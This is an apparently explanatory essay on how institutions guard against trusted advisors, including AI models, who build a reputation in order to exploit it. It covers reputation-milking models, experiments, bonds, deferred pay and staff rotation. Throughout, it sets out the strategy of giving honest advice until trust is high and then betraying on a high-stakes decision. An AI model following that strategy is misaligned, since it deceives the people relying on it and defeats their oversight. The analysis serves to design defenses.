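# Institutional defenses against trusted advisors who build a reputation in order to exploit it

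## Why can an advisor with a perfect record still betray the people who trust it?

An advisor supplies judgment that someone else relies on and cannot easily check. Pension funds take advice from investment consultants, ministers from officials, patients from doctors, and a growing number of institutions from AI models. Most decision-makers, the people or institutions that act on the advice, base their trust on a track record. If an advisor was right last year and the year before, they scrutinize its next recommendation less. An advisor with motives of its own can exploit this habit by giving reliable advice until trust is high, then using that trust for a large one-time gain. Economists have studied this pattern, called reputation milking, since the 1980s.

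Institutions have four main defenses against betrayal by a trusted advisor. They can require a bond, which is money or another asset that the advisor forfeits if the institution proves a betrayal. They can replace advisors on a schedule, whatever their record. They can cap how much of a high-stakes decision may rest on one source, or split the decision among several independent advisors. Finance and government have long experience with all four. How well each defense carries over to an AI model depends on which part of the advisor's calculation about whether to betray it changes, so we need to examine that calculation first.

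### The friend and the enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), the standard account, models a person who makes a series of decisions and must decide whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. Before each decision, the advisor learns a relevant fact, such as whether an investment is sound, and reports it truthfully or falsely. The decision-maker acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. The advisor may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker cannot see which, so they start with a guess and revise it after every report. The decisions vary in importance, and both sides know the stakes before the advisor speaks.

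A friend tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy for good, and the decision-maker ignores it from then on. Each time it gives advice, the enemy can either lie, doing the damage this decision allows but losing all its influence, or tell the truth, helping someone it would rather harm but keeping its influence for a day when more is at stake. It loses little by telling the truth on a small decision, but on a large enough one, lying is worth more to it than everything it could gain later. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) brought the idea into political science, arguing that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend and that partnerships last "until someone cashes in".

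The decision-maker in this model knows that an advisor may be an enemy waiting to betray them. An honest record helps identify friends only if enemies sometimes lie on small decisions. Suppose that half of all advisors are friends and that every enemy tells the truth on every small decision. After ten honest answers, the chance that the advisor is a friend is still 50%, because friends and enemies produce identical records. If enemies are instead impatient and lie on one small decision in five, only about 11% of them would get through ten decisions without a lie, and an advisor with ten honest answers would have about a 90% chance of being a friend.

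In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, enemies randomize between betraying early and waiting for the big decision. If they all waited, a rational decision-maker would discount the advice on that decision, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The enemies who wait gain trust partly because others have exposed themselves by betraying early. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) similarly summarize the models that followed Sobel's, saying that advisors typically build trust first and then destroy it by exploiting it.

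*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) gives conditions under which a patient opportunist is guaranteed to benefit from a reputation for honesty, whichever equilibrium the players end up in. In one version, the audience must think an honest advisor could have made any of the possible announcements. The guarantee can fail if there are announcements that no honest advisor would ever make.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

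In Sobel's model, an enemy can betray the decision-maker only once, because the decision-maker always learns whether the report was true and a friend is never wrong. Real advisors are often wrong, and a stock analyst's optimistic forecast or a credit rating agency's generous grade can fail for innocent reasons. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisors whose private information is noisy. The public then cannot reliably tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

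Some invented numbers show how noise can help an advisor recover from a lie. Suppose an honest advisor is right 80% of the time, while an opportunist with the same information lies half the time and so is right on half its calls. If a decision-maker who is 90% sure that the advisor is honest sees a call go wrong, that confidence falls to 78% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Two correct calls in a row bring it back to just over 90%. In Sobel's model, the same lie would have reduced it to zero. The opportunist here can regain trust after each betrayal with a short spell of good behavior, and then betray the decision-maker again.

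Sobel, Benabou and Laroque all assumed that a good advisor tells the truth. Morris (1997) dropped that assumption and found that a good advisor may lie or hold back to protect its reputation. His example is an investment advisor who knows of a profitable trade but also knows that dishonest advisors recommend similar trades to unload excess stock. Recommending the trade would reduce the credibility the advisor wants to use for the client later, so it may say nothing. Morris showed that when the bad advisor's bias runs in a known direction, there is an equilibrium in which the good advisor tells the truth if the current decision is important enough. If the decision is trivial enough, advice on it carries no information. This is a problem for anyone who tests an advisor on small questions before trusting it with large ones, because small questions are where a bad advisor is most truthful and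 a good one may be least truthful.

### The condition for honesty

An inequality with four terms captures most of this. G is what the advisor can gain by betraying the decision-maker with bad advice on one decision. V is the present value of the future income or influence the advisor would lose if the decision-maker discovered the betrayal. p is the probability that the decision-maker recognizes a betrayal and traces it to the advisor, and B is the bond.

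An advisor that stays honest keeps V and gets its bond back. An advisor that betrays takes G. With probability p it then loses both V and B, and otherwise it keeps them. Its expected loss is therefore p times the sum of the two, and it stays honest as long as the gain is no larger:

G ≤ p × (V + B)

Suppose an investment fund pays its advisor $1 million a year, and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning a dollar received a year from now is worth 90 cents today. Next year's fee is then worth $900,000 today, the fee after that $810,000, and so on. All the future fees together are worth $1 million × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), so V is $9 million. Assume for now that detection is certain and that there is no bond. The advisor will be honest whenever bad advice would gain it less than $9 million. If every decision stays below that amount for fifteen years, the advisor will have a perfect fifteen-year record.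 If bad advice on the next decision would then let it take $20 million, it will take the money, lose $9 million in future fees and be $11 million better off.

The advisor did not change between its fifteen years of honest advice and its betrayal in the sixteenth. Its record was accurate, but covered only decisions in which honesty served its interests.

The result is not very sensitive to the advisor's patience. At a discount factor of 0.95, V rises to $19 million and the advisor still betrays. It holds back only above roughly 0.952. If the fund would catch only half of all betrayals, the advisor's honest range shrinks to decisions worth $4.5 million or less. The fund could try to keep the advisor loyal with higher fees, but to outweigh a $20 million temptation it would have to pay more than $2.2 million every year to guard against a decision that may come once.

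The $9 million counts only fees. Suppose the advisor also knows that the $20 million opportunity will arrive next year, which is the case that most resembles Sobel's enemy. Staying trusted until then is worth $18.9 million, the sum of next year's fee and the $20 million, both discounted by a year. The advisor would therefore turn down a chance to take $15 million this year, and anyone who learned of the refusal would see it as proof of character.

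The inequality treats detection as all or nothing, whereas in Benabou and Laroque's setting trust wears down and recovers. It also assumes an advisor with no conscience, though many human advisors have one. An institution can reasonably make the second assumption, because a defense that works against unscrupulous advisors does not require knowing which advisors are unscrupulous.

### What people do in the laboratory

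Two experiments put human subjects in the advisor's position, and researchers have since begun to run similar games with AI agents. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, closely followed Sobel's model. They recruited 417 people in Paris, mostly undergraduates. In the main version, a sender and a receiver played twenty rounds together. In each round, the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver guessed the number, then learned what it was. One sender in five was a computer that never lied. The rest were people who earned more the further the guess was from the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

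In that version, 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied on the fifth decision, compared with about 14% expected from fully rational players in equilibrium. These senders earned an average of 361 points over the first five decisions, against 292 for senders who had lied sooner. Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 57% kept growing more trusting through the fifth decision, which mattered most. Another 24% grew more trusting at first but turned cautious at the fifth decision. The cautious receivers had expected earnings of 695 points, against 615 for those who kept trusting.

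Receivers had good reason to be cautious, because the 28% figure implies that in every hundred pairings about 22 faced a person carrying out this plan and only 20 faced the honest computer. Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers reasoned too coarsely. Receivers had been told that human senders lie half the time on average, and they seem to have applied that rate evenly to every decision. On that assumption, four truths in a row make the honest computer 80% likely. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is wrong because the senders were choosing when to lie.

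Experience with the tactic helped some receivers guard against it. In the last two of the five games, 30% of those who had already encountered it turned cautious at the key decision, compared with 3% of those who had not.

The 28% figure is of limited use to an institution because each human sender had a quota of roughly ten false messages in twenty, so the experiment measured when people lie, not whether they would choose to lie. In other sessions, the researchers dropped the quota and ended the game at the key decision, and only 5% of senders used the tactic. Neither of the theories they tested explains the drop.

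*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2019) found much more restraint. Its 690 subjects played in groups of one advisor and five investors. Each investor could keep 7 points, or invest and receive points equal to the number of people investing plus a quality score between 0 and 5. The advisor saw a signal of the quality that was right 80% of the time in most versions, then recommended investing or not. The advisor earned 10 points if all five invested and 2 if any held out, except at quality 0, when the advisor earned 10 only if nobody invested. The advisor was tempted to mislead investors at quality 1, because full investment then earned the advisor 10 points but left each investor with 6, one fewer than for not investing.

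Of the 84 advisors in the four main versions, only 12 consistently recommended investment whenever it was in their own interest. Another 44 followed a stricter rule, and the remaining 28 followed no clear rule. Among groups that had started out reluctant to invest, advisors who recommended investment at quality 2 and above, but not at quality 1, were more than twice as likely as other advisors to have above-median earnings. After a recommendation that turned out badly, about 0.7 fewer investors followed the next two recommendations to invest, but the effect had faded by the third.

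The advisors then moved to new groups, who saw their history. When they recommended investing, advisors with no past bad recommendations drew an average of 4.08 investors out of five, compared with 2.92 for those with two or more. Cooper and colleagues checked whether investors were only reacting to new bad advice, and found that the old record still counted against the advisor.

The inequality reconciles the two experiments fairly well. In *Fool Me Once*, the advisor could gain at most 8 extra points from any decision, and for most of the game many more decisions lay ahead, so V was large relative to G. In the Paris experiment, one decision was worth five times as much as the others. The stakes were small in both, with average earnings of about $24 and €15, but the comparison suggests that an advisor's good conduct over a run of similar decisions is weak evidence of how they will act in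 an unusually large one.

### When a good name gives license

Besides giving the advisor something to lose, a reputation can make the advisor harder to catch. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) examines reputation for competence, whereas Sobel examined reputation for honesty. In Schottmüller's model, the advisor recommends one of several options. One option suits the decision-maker and one pays the advisor a bonus, but these are seldom the same option. A competent advisor has useful but imperfect information, while an incompetent one guesses. The decision-maker learns only whether the recommended option was suitable.

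An advisor whose competence is in doubt has a strong reason to try hard, because the next bad outcome may get it fired. Once the decision-maker is nearly certain that the advisor is competent, a failure or two looks like bad luck, so the advisor can recommend the option that serves its own interests. The decision-maker anticipates this, so in equilibrium it sometimes fires even an advisor it believes to be highly competent. It values an advisor most while it is still unsure of the advisor's competence. Both sides would be better off if the advisor could commit to honest advice, but in the model it cannot.

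Schottmüller illustrates this with the stock analyst Jack Grubman, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined $15 million and banned from the industry for life in 2003. Grubman had issued a "buy" recommendation for AT&T and wrote in a private email that it was part of a plan to get his children into a prestigious preschool. He later said he had invented the story to impress a friend. Investors had stopped listening to him by the time of the ban, but they apparently still thought him competent, since a small company's share price rose when it hired him as a consultant a year later.

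A strong reputation affects the inequality in several ways. It raises V, because a famous advisor has more to lose. It also lowers p, because observers explain the advisor's failures charitably, and raises G, because people bring the advisor their largest decisions. Whether the advisor becomes safer or more dangerous depends on which effect is largest, and theory alone does not settle that. Some modelers assume the answer. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) includes a seller who misrepresents a bad product with a probability equal to the buyer's current trust divided by a constant. If the constant is 2, the seller misrepresents 45% of its bad products when trust is 0.9 and 10% when trust is 0.2. The rule is a precise version of the worry, but it is not evidence for the worry because it is an assumption of the model.

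The closest thing to a test in *Fool Me Once* gave a mildly reassuring result. In one version, the researchers raised the accuracy of the advisor's signal from 80% to 90%, and everyone knew it. Advisors used their standing to push for investment, recommending it about 15 percentage points more often, and investors followed them more readily. But at these stakes the investors also earned more, even after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of mistaken signals.

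### Which term each defense changes

Limiting how much of the fund's money can move on the advisor's advice lowers G, because a betrayal can then take only part of the $20 million. Splitting the decision among several advisors also lowers G, because none of them can determine it alone. It may also raise p, since the decision-maker can see which answer disagrees with the others and check it.

Rotation is harder to assess because it lowers both G and V. A newcomer has had less time to build trust, so decision-makers are less likely to give it the decision on which betrayal would gain it the most. But an advisor that must leave in a year, whatever it does, has only one more year's fee to lose. In the example, that fee is worth $900,000 today, so most of the $9 million that had kept the advisor honest on smaller matters is gone. In Schottmüller's model, a known final date rules out advice altogether.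 The advisor has no reason to be honest in the last period, so the decision-maker dismisses it beforehand. The previous period then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the start.

A bond raises B and, at least on paper, leaves the other terms unchanged. The fund can keep relying on the same advisor for the same decisions. It needs an asset large enough to cover the advisor's $11 million net gain from betrayal, and larger still if the fund might fail to notice or prove the betrayal.

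## How large must a bond be to make betrayal a loss?

Rearranging the honesty condition gives the smallest bond that keeps an advisor honest:

B ≥ G ÷ p − V

The advisor in the example could take $20 million and would lose $9 million in future fees if caught. If the fund is certain to catch a betrayal, it needs a bond of $11 million. If it would catch only half of all betrayals, the advisor must stand to lose $40 million in total, so the bond rises to $31 million. If it would catch only one in ten, the bond rises to $191 million.

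Better monitoring therefore greatly reduces the bond required. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 60% cuts it from $31 million to about $24 million. A fixed end date raises it. On the last day of the contract, the bond has to cover the whole $20 million if detection is certain, or $40 million if the chance of detection is 50%.

The fund also has to set the bond before it knows how much the advisor could gain by betraying it. If the advisor has posted $11 million and later gets a chance to take $30 million, it will take the money and come out ahead even if detection is certain.

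### Entrance fees and high pay

The best-known proposal for bonding agents is in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974). To discourage law enforcers from taking bribes, Becker and Stigler suggested paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed, and recovering the cost by charging each enforcer an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond. Enforcers earn a return on it through their higher salary and get it back as a pension, unless their employer dismisses them for corruption.

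Consider a two-year job in which an inspector could take a $100,000 bribe in either year, with a 50% chance of being caught and dismissed. A dismissed inspector would lose that year's extra pay and any extra pay due later. In the second year no later pay is due, so that year's extra pay must be $200,000 for the expected loss to match the bribe. In the first year the inspector also risks losing that $200,000, which is worth $180,000 at a discount factor of 0.9, so another $20,000 is enough. Together, the two payments are worth $200,000 on the first day, and the government can charge that amount as the entrance fee. An honest inspector then breaks even, and the scheme adds no net cost for taxpayers.

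Few inspectors have $200,000 to hand over. An employer can drop the fee and keep the high pay, which preserves the incentive at the employer's expense. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed the same arrangement between sellers and customers when no court will enforce a promise of quality. They assumed that if a seller cheats anyone, every customer learns at once and stops buying. Even then, a seller loses nothing by cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because it would have made no profit on future sales. To keep sellers honest, the price has to be high enough that the future profits they would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain.

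A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, but a cheat collects it only once, while an honest seller collects it every period. Klein and Leffler calculated that with interest at 5%, some price will keep a seller honest unless cheating would let it expand its output about twentyfold. They also pointed out that a seller can put up a bond by spending money, for instance on advertising, that it could not recover if it left the business. They credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

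*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, working paper 1980, final version 1983) derives the premium that stops a firm from choosing to "milk its reputation". Suppose a good product costs $100 to make and a shoddy one $60, buyers cannot tell them apart until after the purchase, and the interest rate is 10%. A cheat saves $40 once. An honest seller who charges $104 makes $4 every period, and at 10% interest that income is also worth $40. The premium is therefore the interest rate times the saving from cheating. If half of all shoddy products go unnoticed, the premium doubles to $8.

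New sellers in Shapiro's model have no reputation, so at first they must sell the $100 product for $60. They lose $40 on the first sale and earn it back at $4 a period. The early loss serves the same purpose as Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, without anyone having to hold a deposit.

### What a bond costs an honest advisor

Keeping the advisor honest through pay alone would cost the fund about $1.22 million a year on top of the present fee. An $11 million bond held in an account that pays no interest would cost the fund the same amount. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.9 wants a return of about 11% a year on capital it ties up, so it would want the fund to pay it $1.22 million a year for posting the bond. The bond therefore saves the fund only as much as the deposit earns, or $440,000 a year at 4% interest.

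Making the advisor absorb the remaining cost would be self-defeating. The advisor would keep only about $218,000 of its $1 million fee after paying for the deposit, so it would have much less to lose by being dismissed. The fund would then need a larger bond to compensate.

Many honest advisors could not raise $11 million on any terms. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives an example of what an employer can do when its agent has nothing to forfeit. A company earns either 400 or nothing. Hard work by its executive raises the chance of earning 400 from 50% to 90%, but the effort is as bad for the executive as losing 10. The company cannot fine the executive for failure, so it pays 25 for success and nothing otherwise. Allowing for the effort, the executive expects to gain 12.5, compared with 5 in another job. The company still benefits, because it expects to keep 337.5,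 compared with 195 if it paid the going rate and got no effort. An AI model is an extreme case of the same problem because it has no money of its own.

However, lack of money may not be the main reason that bonds are rare. In *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, Arvan and Esfahani (1993) argued that if it were, employers would prefer workers with savings, and wages would rise more steeply over a career than they do. They think workers are afraid that the employer will keep the bond. A firm that takes bonds can hire many people, accuse them all of shirking and keep the money. Each new worker adds to what the firm can steal, but its reputation has limited value, so with enough workers, stealing becomes profitable. A court could order the money returned, but by then the firm may have spent it.

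Even with only one advisor, the fund in the example would hold $11 million that it could keep by alleging a betrayal. An independent escrow agent would remove most of this temptation, especially if forfeited money went to someone other than the fund. *Verification Institutions in Financing Transactions* (Mann 1999) describes two other remedies. One is to use an asset worth far more to the person who posts it than to whoever would seize it. A professional license is such an asset, since losing it can end a career and revoking it earns the regulator nothing. The other is to choose a holder whose reputation would suffer if it seized a bond unfairly.

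Even a fair holder sometimes takes an honest advisor's bond by mistake. If an honest advisor has a 2% chance each year of losing the bond over a recommendation that merely turned out badly, an $11 million bond costs it an expected $220,000 a year, and a $31 million bond costs it $620,000. Honest advisors may turn down the job on those terms.

The law can also limit the size of a bond. Mann argues that the two sides would often want a bond larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of discovery, because neither can foresee how strong a future temptation will be. Judges see the contract after the fact and tend not to enforce sums that look like penalties. A $31 million forfeiture for a $20 million betrayal looks like one, although it is the smallest sum that deters when half of all betrayals go undetected. Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring the bond by law.

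### Suspicion and proof

The honesty condition uses the same detection probability for dismissal and for loss of the bond, but the fund can dismiss an advisor on suspicion alone. To collect a bond, it normally has to convince an arbitrator or a court that the advice was dishonest, which is hard because the results of dishonest advice often look like bad luck. Suppose the fund would suspect 50% of betrayals but could prove only 25%. The risk of dismissal then offsets $4.5 million of the $20 million temptation. Since the advisor would forfeit the bond in only a quarter of betrayals, it would have to be $62 million to offset the remaining $15.5 million.

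This is the best argument for high pay over deposits. Klein and Leffler's customers can stop buying without evidence, so their mechanism works even for qualities that nobody could prove in court, such as the taste of a hamburger. The fund could narrow the gap by tying the bond to events that are easier to establish than bad faith. Mann notes that lenders can usually seize collateral when a borrower misses a payment, whatever the borrower intended. For an advisor, the equivalent might be taking an undisclosed payment from a company whose product it recommended.

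Whoever makes such payments can also raise them to make betrayal more tempting. *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors* (Gervais and Thanassoulis, 2025) models a market in which clients pay more for advisors with a clean record, which gives the advisors something to lose. But an investment fund with a high-fee product pays commissions to advisors who steer clients into it. When the regulator gets better at catching misconduct, a clean record becomes more valuable, and the fund raises its commissions to cancel out the effect. Misconduct falls only once detection is so good that the fund no longer finds the commissions worth paying, partly because many go to advisors who would have recommended the product anyway.

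Gervais and Thanassoulis also cite earlier research in which more than 12% of US financial advisors acquired a misconduct record between 2005 and 2015. The value of a clean record evidently did not deter everyone. If a company could profit from corrupting an advisor, a decision-maker should base the size of the bond on what that company could afford to offer, which may be far more than the advisor's current commission.

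### Insurance and surety bonds

Many arrangements called bonds do little to deter the advisor. A fidelity bond, for example, is insurance against dishonesty by the people who handle an organization's money. If one of them steals, the insurer pays the organization. The thief loses nothing through the bond unless the insurer pursues them for repayment or other insurers later refuse to cover them.

The main US law on private pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, requires fidelity bonds for most people who handle a pension plan's money. The bond must cover at least 10% of the amount the person handled in the previous year, but generally need not exceed $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds its own employer's stock. Someone who handles $5 million therefore needs as large a bond as someone who handles $5 billion. Congress set the $500,000 ceiling in 1974, and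 inflation has since eroded more than 80% of its value. A $500,000 bond is less than 5% of the $11 million in the example, and would repay 2.5% of a $20 million theft. An investment consultant who gives advice but never handles the money generally needs no bond under this law.

Construction contractors use surety bonds, which deter more because the contractor remains liable. If the contractor fails to finish a project, the surety company must finish it or pay the customer, and can then demand reimbursement from the contractor. Rasmusen reports that the contractors who built San Francisco's BART subway system had to post bonds for 100% of the contract. He also reports that a surety would typically guarantee between five and twenty times a contractor's net worth for an annual fee of 0.6% of the bond, though these terms are now at least twenty years old.

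On those terms, an advisor with a net worth of between $550,000 and $2.2 million could get an $11 million bond for $66,000 a year, which seems to put the bond within reach of an honest advisor without much money. But if a dishonest advisor worth $550,000 takes $20 million and hides it, the surety can recover only $550,000. The client would receive $11 million, while the advisor would lose only about a twentieth of that, plus its future fees.

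A surety with $11 million at risk has a reason to investigate an advisor before vouching for it. Such an investigation helps against contractors who are short of money or have abandoned projects, but it helps less against an advisor who is building a reputation in order to exploit it, because a careful investigator would find an excellent record. It is also much harder to establish that an advisor has given dishonest advice than that a contractor has left a bridge unfinished.

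### Deposits from brokerage firms

FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms, has required deposits from some of them under a rule it adopted in 2021. The rule, *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations*, applies to firms whose disciplinary records are much worse than those of similar-sized competitors. FINRA can order such a firm to put cash or securities in a restricted account, and the firm has to show why it should not. FINRA controls withdrawals but does not keep the deposit as a fine. It normally refuses withdrawals while customers have large claims pending or unpaid awards. Once a firm has left FINRA, it can normally get the money back if it commits to using it to pay what it owes customers.

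FINRA's June 2026 decision in *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* shows how the regulator sets the amount. A hearing officer approved a deposit of $133,000 for a firm with about 300 customers and $3 million in revenue in 2024. FINRA's staff first calculated a range from 5% of the firm's average quarterly payroll ($23,348) to 10% of its average quarterly revenue ($75,667). They then scored the firm on its staff's disciplinary histories, its supervision and its recent inspections. Its score of 8, on a scale from 3 to 9 where 9 is worst, put the initial figure at $66,947. The staff doubled that figure, the most their method allows, because customers had $6.07 million in claims pending against the firm, about eighteen times its spare capital. They had tested multipliers as high as 10.

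FINRA's rule bases the deposit on what a firm can afford without seriously threatening its ability to operate over the next year, whereas the bond formula starts from what the firm could gain by cheating. The deposit under FINRA's rule was 2% of the pending claims and 1.2% of the $11 million in the example. The firm argued that even this would be a hardship. It closed in late April, three weeks after the hearing and two months before the decision, though the decision does not say that the deposit was the reason.

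FINRA later expelled the firm and barred its two cofounders for churning, or trading excessively in customers' accounts to generate commissions. According to Traders Union's *FINRA expels Reid & Rudiger, bars cofounders over excessive trading violations*, the misconduct affected 20 accounts over six years and generated about $2 million in commissions and trading costs, and the customers lost $2.7 million. A $133,000 deposit would have been a small deterrent even if the firm had posted it before the churning began.

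The rule requires a deposit only after a firm has accumulated settlements, awards or investigations, so an advisor that gives honest advice for fifteen years in preparation for one betrayal would never have to post one.

FINRA has asked for larger sums. It set a maximum deposit of $1,851,000 for another firm, about 17% of the $11 million. But a hearing officer sent the case back for reconsideration in July, in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026).

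FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34*, which announced the rule, said the regulator expected the financial impact of a deposit to change firms' behavior. The threat of a deposit did change whom firms employed: *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reported that firms had dismissed brokers with bad records to stay under the threshold. It also reported that a search of FINRA's database found no restricted firms nine months after the regulator began the process of publicly labeling them. The rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the designation by dismissing brokers. Customers of firms that do so may be safer, but a dismissed broker can look for work at a firm with more room under the threshold.

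### Holding back pay

An employer can build up a bond by delaying part of the agent's pay. Medieval Italian city-states did this. From the late twelfth century, many hired a *podestà*, a chief magistrate from another city, to govern and judge for six months or a year. An outsider was less likely than a local noble to favor one of the city's feuding families, but when he was about to leave, he had little to fear from the people he had governed.

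The cities therefore made the magistrate stay for a number of days after his term while officials audited his conduct and heard complaints from residents. He could be fined if they found he had taken bribes or abused his office. Cities often withheld the last installment of his salary until the audit was over. In the formula, the audit raised p and the unpaid salary served as B. Many of these magistrates moved from city to city throughout their careers, so a bad verdict could also deprive them of future appointments, which kept V above zero after the term had ended. A faction that had lost a case before the magistrate could use the audit to take revenge, the same weakness Arvan and Esfahani found in employers' bonds.

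Bank regulators now require something similar. In the UK, banks must defer at least 40% of the larger bonuses they award to staff who can expose the bank to serious risk. The bank can cancel deferred pay if misconduct comes to light before it is paid, and can claw back bonuses already paid, generally for at least seven years after the award. In October 2025 UK regulators roughly halved the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers, to four years. They also let banks start paying the deferred part after one year. The most senior bankers had previously waited three.

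These changes reduce what a banker has at stake. Suppose a bank defers $1 million of an executive's bonus every year. If it pays each deferred bonus in four equal annual installments, it owes the executive $2.5 million just after each new award. On a seven-year schedule with no payment before the third year, it would owe $5 million. The bank can still try to claw back the difference, but recovering money the executive may have spent is harder than withholding it.

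Top executives can have much more than $11 million at risk. Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and by April 2017 the bank's board had canceled or recovered about $69 million of the pay of John Stumpf, its former chief executive. Most of this was stock and other pay that the bank could take back under existing terms, so it was already at risk during the misconduct, but that risk did not lead Stumpf to stop the misconduct. A large B has little effect on someone who thinks p is close to zero, or who does not expect to be held responsible for what subordinates do.

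Statistical evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that UK banks became less risky after regulators imposed rules on bankers' pay, including deferral, although more chief executives also left voluntarily. But risk-taking is not the same as betrayal, and other banking rules were changing in the same years.

The evidence on clawbacks is closer to the question, because it concerns executives who mislead the people relying on their reports. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, compared US companies that adopted clawbacks with similar companies that did not. The adopters' financial reports became more reliable, and investors gave more weight to their announced earnings. These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so some may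 have been improving their reporting anyway.

*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015) found that companies with clawbacks relied less on accounting adjustments to inflate their profits, which can lead to a restatement and trigger the clawback. They turned instead to business decisions, such as cutting research spending, that raise this year's profit at the expense of later years and require no restatement. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. An investment advisor who would forfeit a bond for taking undisclosed commissions could respond similarly, by arranging a reward that the contract does not mention, such as a well-paid job a few years later.

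## Does replacing advisors on a schedule prevent betrayal or set its date?

Unlike claiming a bond, replacing advisors on a schedule doesn't require an institution to prove betrayal or accuse anyone. Companies rotate their auditors, customs services move officers between border posts, and many constitutions limit how long a president may serve. But advisors who know the schedule also know when they will have no more fees to lose by betraying the institution.

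### What a five-year term does to the advisor's calculation

With no end date, the advisor in the example has $9 million of future fees at stake. Suppose the fund limits every advisor to five years. In the first year, the advisor has four more fees to come, worth about $3.1 million today. That value falls to $2.4 million in the second year, $1.7 million in the third, $900,000 in the fourth and zero in the fifth. Even if the fund catches every betrayal, the threat of dismissal cannot outweigh a gain larger than the value of the remaining fees. This weakening of good conduct as a relationship nears a known end is called the last-period effect.

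On these figures alone, rotation makes betrayal more attractive in every year of the term. Rotation can still help if it reduces how much the advisor can take. Suppose this amount grows by $1.25 million with each year of service, as the fund comes to trust the advisor, until it reaches $20 million in the sixteenth year. Without a term limit, an opportunist does best to wait until then. With a five-year term, it waits until the fifth year and takes $6.25 million. If its next two successors are also opportunists, the fund loses $6.25 million every five years, for a total of $18.75 million over fifteen years, instead of $20 million in the sixteenth.

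If one advisor in five is an opportunist, a fund's expected loss is $3.75 million over fifteen years with rotation and $4 million over sixteen years without it. But rotation raises the chance of at least one betrayal from 20% to 49%, because the fund hires three advisors instead of one. Rotation replaces a small chance of a very large loss with a bigger chance of a moderate one, which is good for an institution that could survive losing $6 million but not $20 million.

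Rotation limits the damage only if the fund is slow to trust new advisors. If an advisor could take only $2 million in its fifth year, three opportunists in a row would cost the fund $6 million. But if the fund gives each newcomer its largest decisions by the third year, perhaps because the newcomer has a famous name, every opportunist will reach its final year able to take $20 million and with nothing to lose.

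Rotation can also break up a corrupt partnership between the advisor and an outsider, and it brings in a successor who may discover what the previous advisor did. The risk of discovery deters the departing advisor only if it still has something to lose, such as a bond, unpaid wages or a reputation that follows it to its next client. Without any of these, a 90% chance of being caught in the final year deters no better than a 50% chance. Many professionals do have such a reputation. If another client would pay the advisor the same fee and would hear about a betrayal, the advisor has as much to lose as it would if this contract continued.

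### Why rotation disrupts bribery

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a Bonn laboratory in *Staff Rotation* (1999; later journal version 2004), comparing the behavior of 54 people, mostly students, with that of 36 people in an earlier experiment. Half played firms and half played public officials, for thirty rounds.

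In each round, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. The firm paid a fee of 2 talers for each offer, and the official received three times any bribe they accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, worth 36 talers to each player, or a manipulated one, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to the official. A manipulated decision also cost each of the other sixteen people in the session 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. In the earlier experiment, the same two people played together throughout. In the new one, the software paired players afresh each round and did not reveal who was playing with whom.

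Re-matching the pairs cut the average bribe offered by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. The share of rounds that ended in a manipulated decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

The payoffs help explain why. If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official returns the favor, each ends up with 48 talers, 12 more than from honest dealing. But an official who takes the bribe and then decides honestly gets 54. Apart from a sense of obligation, only the hope of more bribes gives the official a reason to keep the bargain. Future income therefore keeps the official reliable to the briber, much as it keeps the advisor reliable to the fund, and rotation removes that income. In Abbink's data, officials who had received an offer were less likely to return the favor when the pairs kept changing.

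Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found the same change among people playing officials in both countries. The German firms seemed to anticipate this change and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The Chinese firms did not significantly reduce theirs, perhaps because they expected even a stranger to return a favor.

*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which officials who took a bribe were committed to returning the favor. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. By contrast, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), a Czech variation on Abbink's design, found more bribery with rotation than without it, and the time between rotations made no difference.

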